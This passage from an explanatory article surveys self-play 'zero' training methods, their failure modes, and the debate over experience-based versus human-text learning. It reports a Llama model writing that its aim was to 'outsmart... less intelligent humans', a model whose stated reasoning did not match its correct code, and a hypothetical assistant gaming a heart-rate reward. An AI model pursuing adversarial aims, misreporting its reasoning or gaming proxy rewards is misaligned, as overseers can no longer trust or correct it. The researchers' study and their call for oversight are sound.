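| J-Zero, checkable tasks | A trained judge | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.9 | 54.4 |
| J-Zero, open-ended tasks | A trained judge | Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.6 | 20.8 |

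### Where the loops go wrong

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose six of ten answers are 12 and four are 15, and 15 is right. Majority voting labels 12 as correct, so GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.82 and each 15 an advantage of −1.22. The next vote will favour 12 more strongly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and finds that the majority is wrong much more often on hard questions.

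*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its own majority answers to the 2025 AIME, nearly all of which were wrong. Its answers to each problem came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

R-Zero discards questions on which all the Solver's answers agree, which gives it some protection. But its Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which those answers are split, and the majority vote is least reliable on those questions. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In the fourth round, the model's mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 46.5%. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round.

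Loss of variety is another likely cause of such declines. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to the same kinds of question in later rounds. The comparison also depends on shared wording, so a question about loaves in a bakery and one about crates on a train can count as different even if both need the same equation.

Some loops keep improving for longer. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, though a version whose Judge didn't learn stopped improving after about three. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, was still improving in its fifth round.

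Running code prevents wrong answers from earning rewards, but it doesn't check the reasoning. In one example in *Absolute Zero*, the model had to write the sorting program described above from its inputs and outputs. In its reasoning, the model wrongly claimed that two of the outputs should be 13 and 0. It then wrote a correct program, which gives 17 and 5, as the examples required.

Zhao and colleagues were more troubled by text from their Llama model. While planning a puzzle, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several such cases. The human-written instructions asked for a difficult "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", so the model may have been exaggerating its assignment. The text doesn't show that it had a plan against anyone. But people have fewer chances to notice if something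 goes wrong when a model writes its own training problems, and the researchers conclude that this kind of training still needs oversight.

### How much human data remains

The "zero" in these names refers to the training problems. All four methods start from language models pretrained on human text, and people wrote the instructions for proposing tasks. J-Zero's Judge also started as a reward model already trained on preference data to compare answers. Even when the Judge was not trained further, J-Zero's open-ended score rose from 9.6 to 16.4, well over half of its total gain. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such model, so J-Zero's lead over them comes partly from that preference data.

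A base model's prior knowledge affects how much it gains from training. With Absolute Zero, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This fits the view that such training mostly sharpens existing abilities, although a stronger model could also be better at discovering new ones.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing data by definition. They propose agents that would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. These agents would act through computers and instruments, and could reason in forms other than human language. Their rewards would come from the measurable consequences of their actions. A fitness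 assistant, for instance, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and use the user's feedback to adjust what counts as success.

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. It hired six people, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to provide Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company "anti-LLM" and its planned systems "superlearners".

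In July 2026, Sutton announced his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The company aims to build an agent that keeps learning while it runs, on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

Sutton and Javed also object to the synthetic data that self-play loops generate. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. A model that invents mathematics questions and votes on the answers doesn't get those updates from the world.

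By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have published results from a trained system. The funding and hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but aren't evidence that it works.

### The case for keeping human text

Human text records the results of work that would take very long to repeat. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can simulate chess. If each game were instead an experiment that took a day, running 44 million in sequence would take about 120,000 years. Running 10,000 at once would still take 12 years. Written records let a system start from experiments people have already done. They also contain facts that new experience can't recover, such as what a witness said in a trial a century ago.

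Most activities also lack an exact reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is hard to apply to dialogue or creative writing. Silver and Sutton's proposal to base rewards on measurable consequences would help with some tasks, but a measurement can be a poor substitute for the goal. An assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might discourage exercise on the days it takes readings. User feedback could correct this, but the system would then depend on human judgement again.

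The strongest practical argument for keeping human text is that models first trained on it are making discoveries, including the Jacobian counterexample of July 2026. AlphaProof, the leading example in Silver and Sutton's essay, also began with human proofs. The essay therefore supports adding experience to human data more than it supports leaving human data out.

### Whether imitation can lead to discovery

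Sutton argues that generative models trained by supervised learning can't discover anything, because discovery requires trying something new and finding out whether it is good. Supervised learning only measures how closely a model's output matches its examples. If the model produces a new idea better than all of the examples, training treats the difference as an error. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton wrote that AI agents should be able to discover as people do, instead of containing what people have discovered.

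This is a sound objection to imitation on its own, but a model trained by imitation can still supply ideas for a search or an evaluator to test. AlphaGo's search found that move 37 was good although the human-trained policy rated it very unlikely, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator picks out the best of a language model's suggestions. Sutton could fairly answer that the search and the evaluator make these discoveries possible, but both also need a source of promising ideas, and human text has been a very good one.

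Zhao and colleagues mention Minimo, a 2024 program that starts from random weights and a set of axioms and learns to propose mathematical conjectures and prove them. Its developers solved the problem of getting a first success by allowing it to generate only well-formed statements. Minimo improved in elementary logic, arithmetic and group theory without human text, but this work is far from the research problems that language models now solve.
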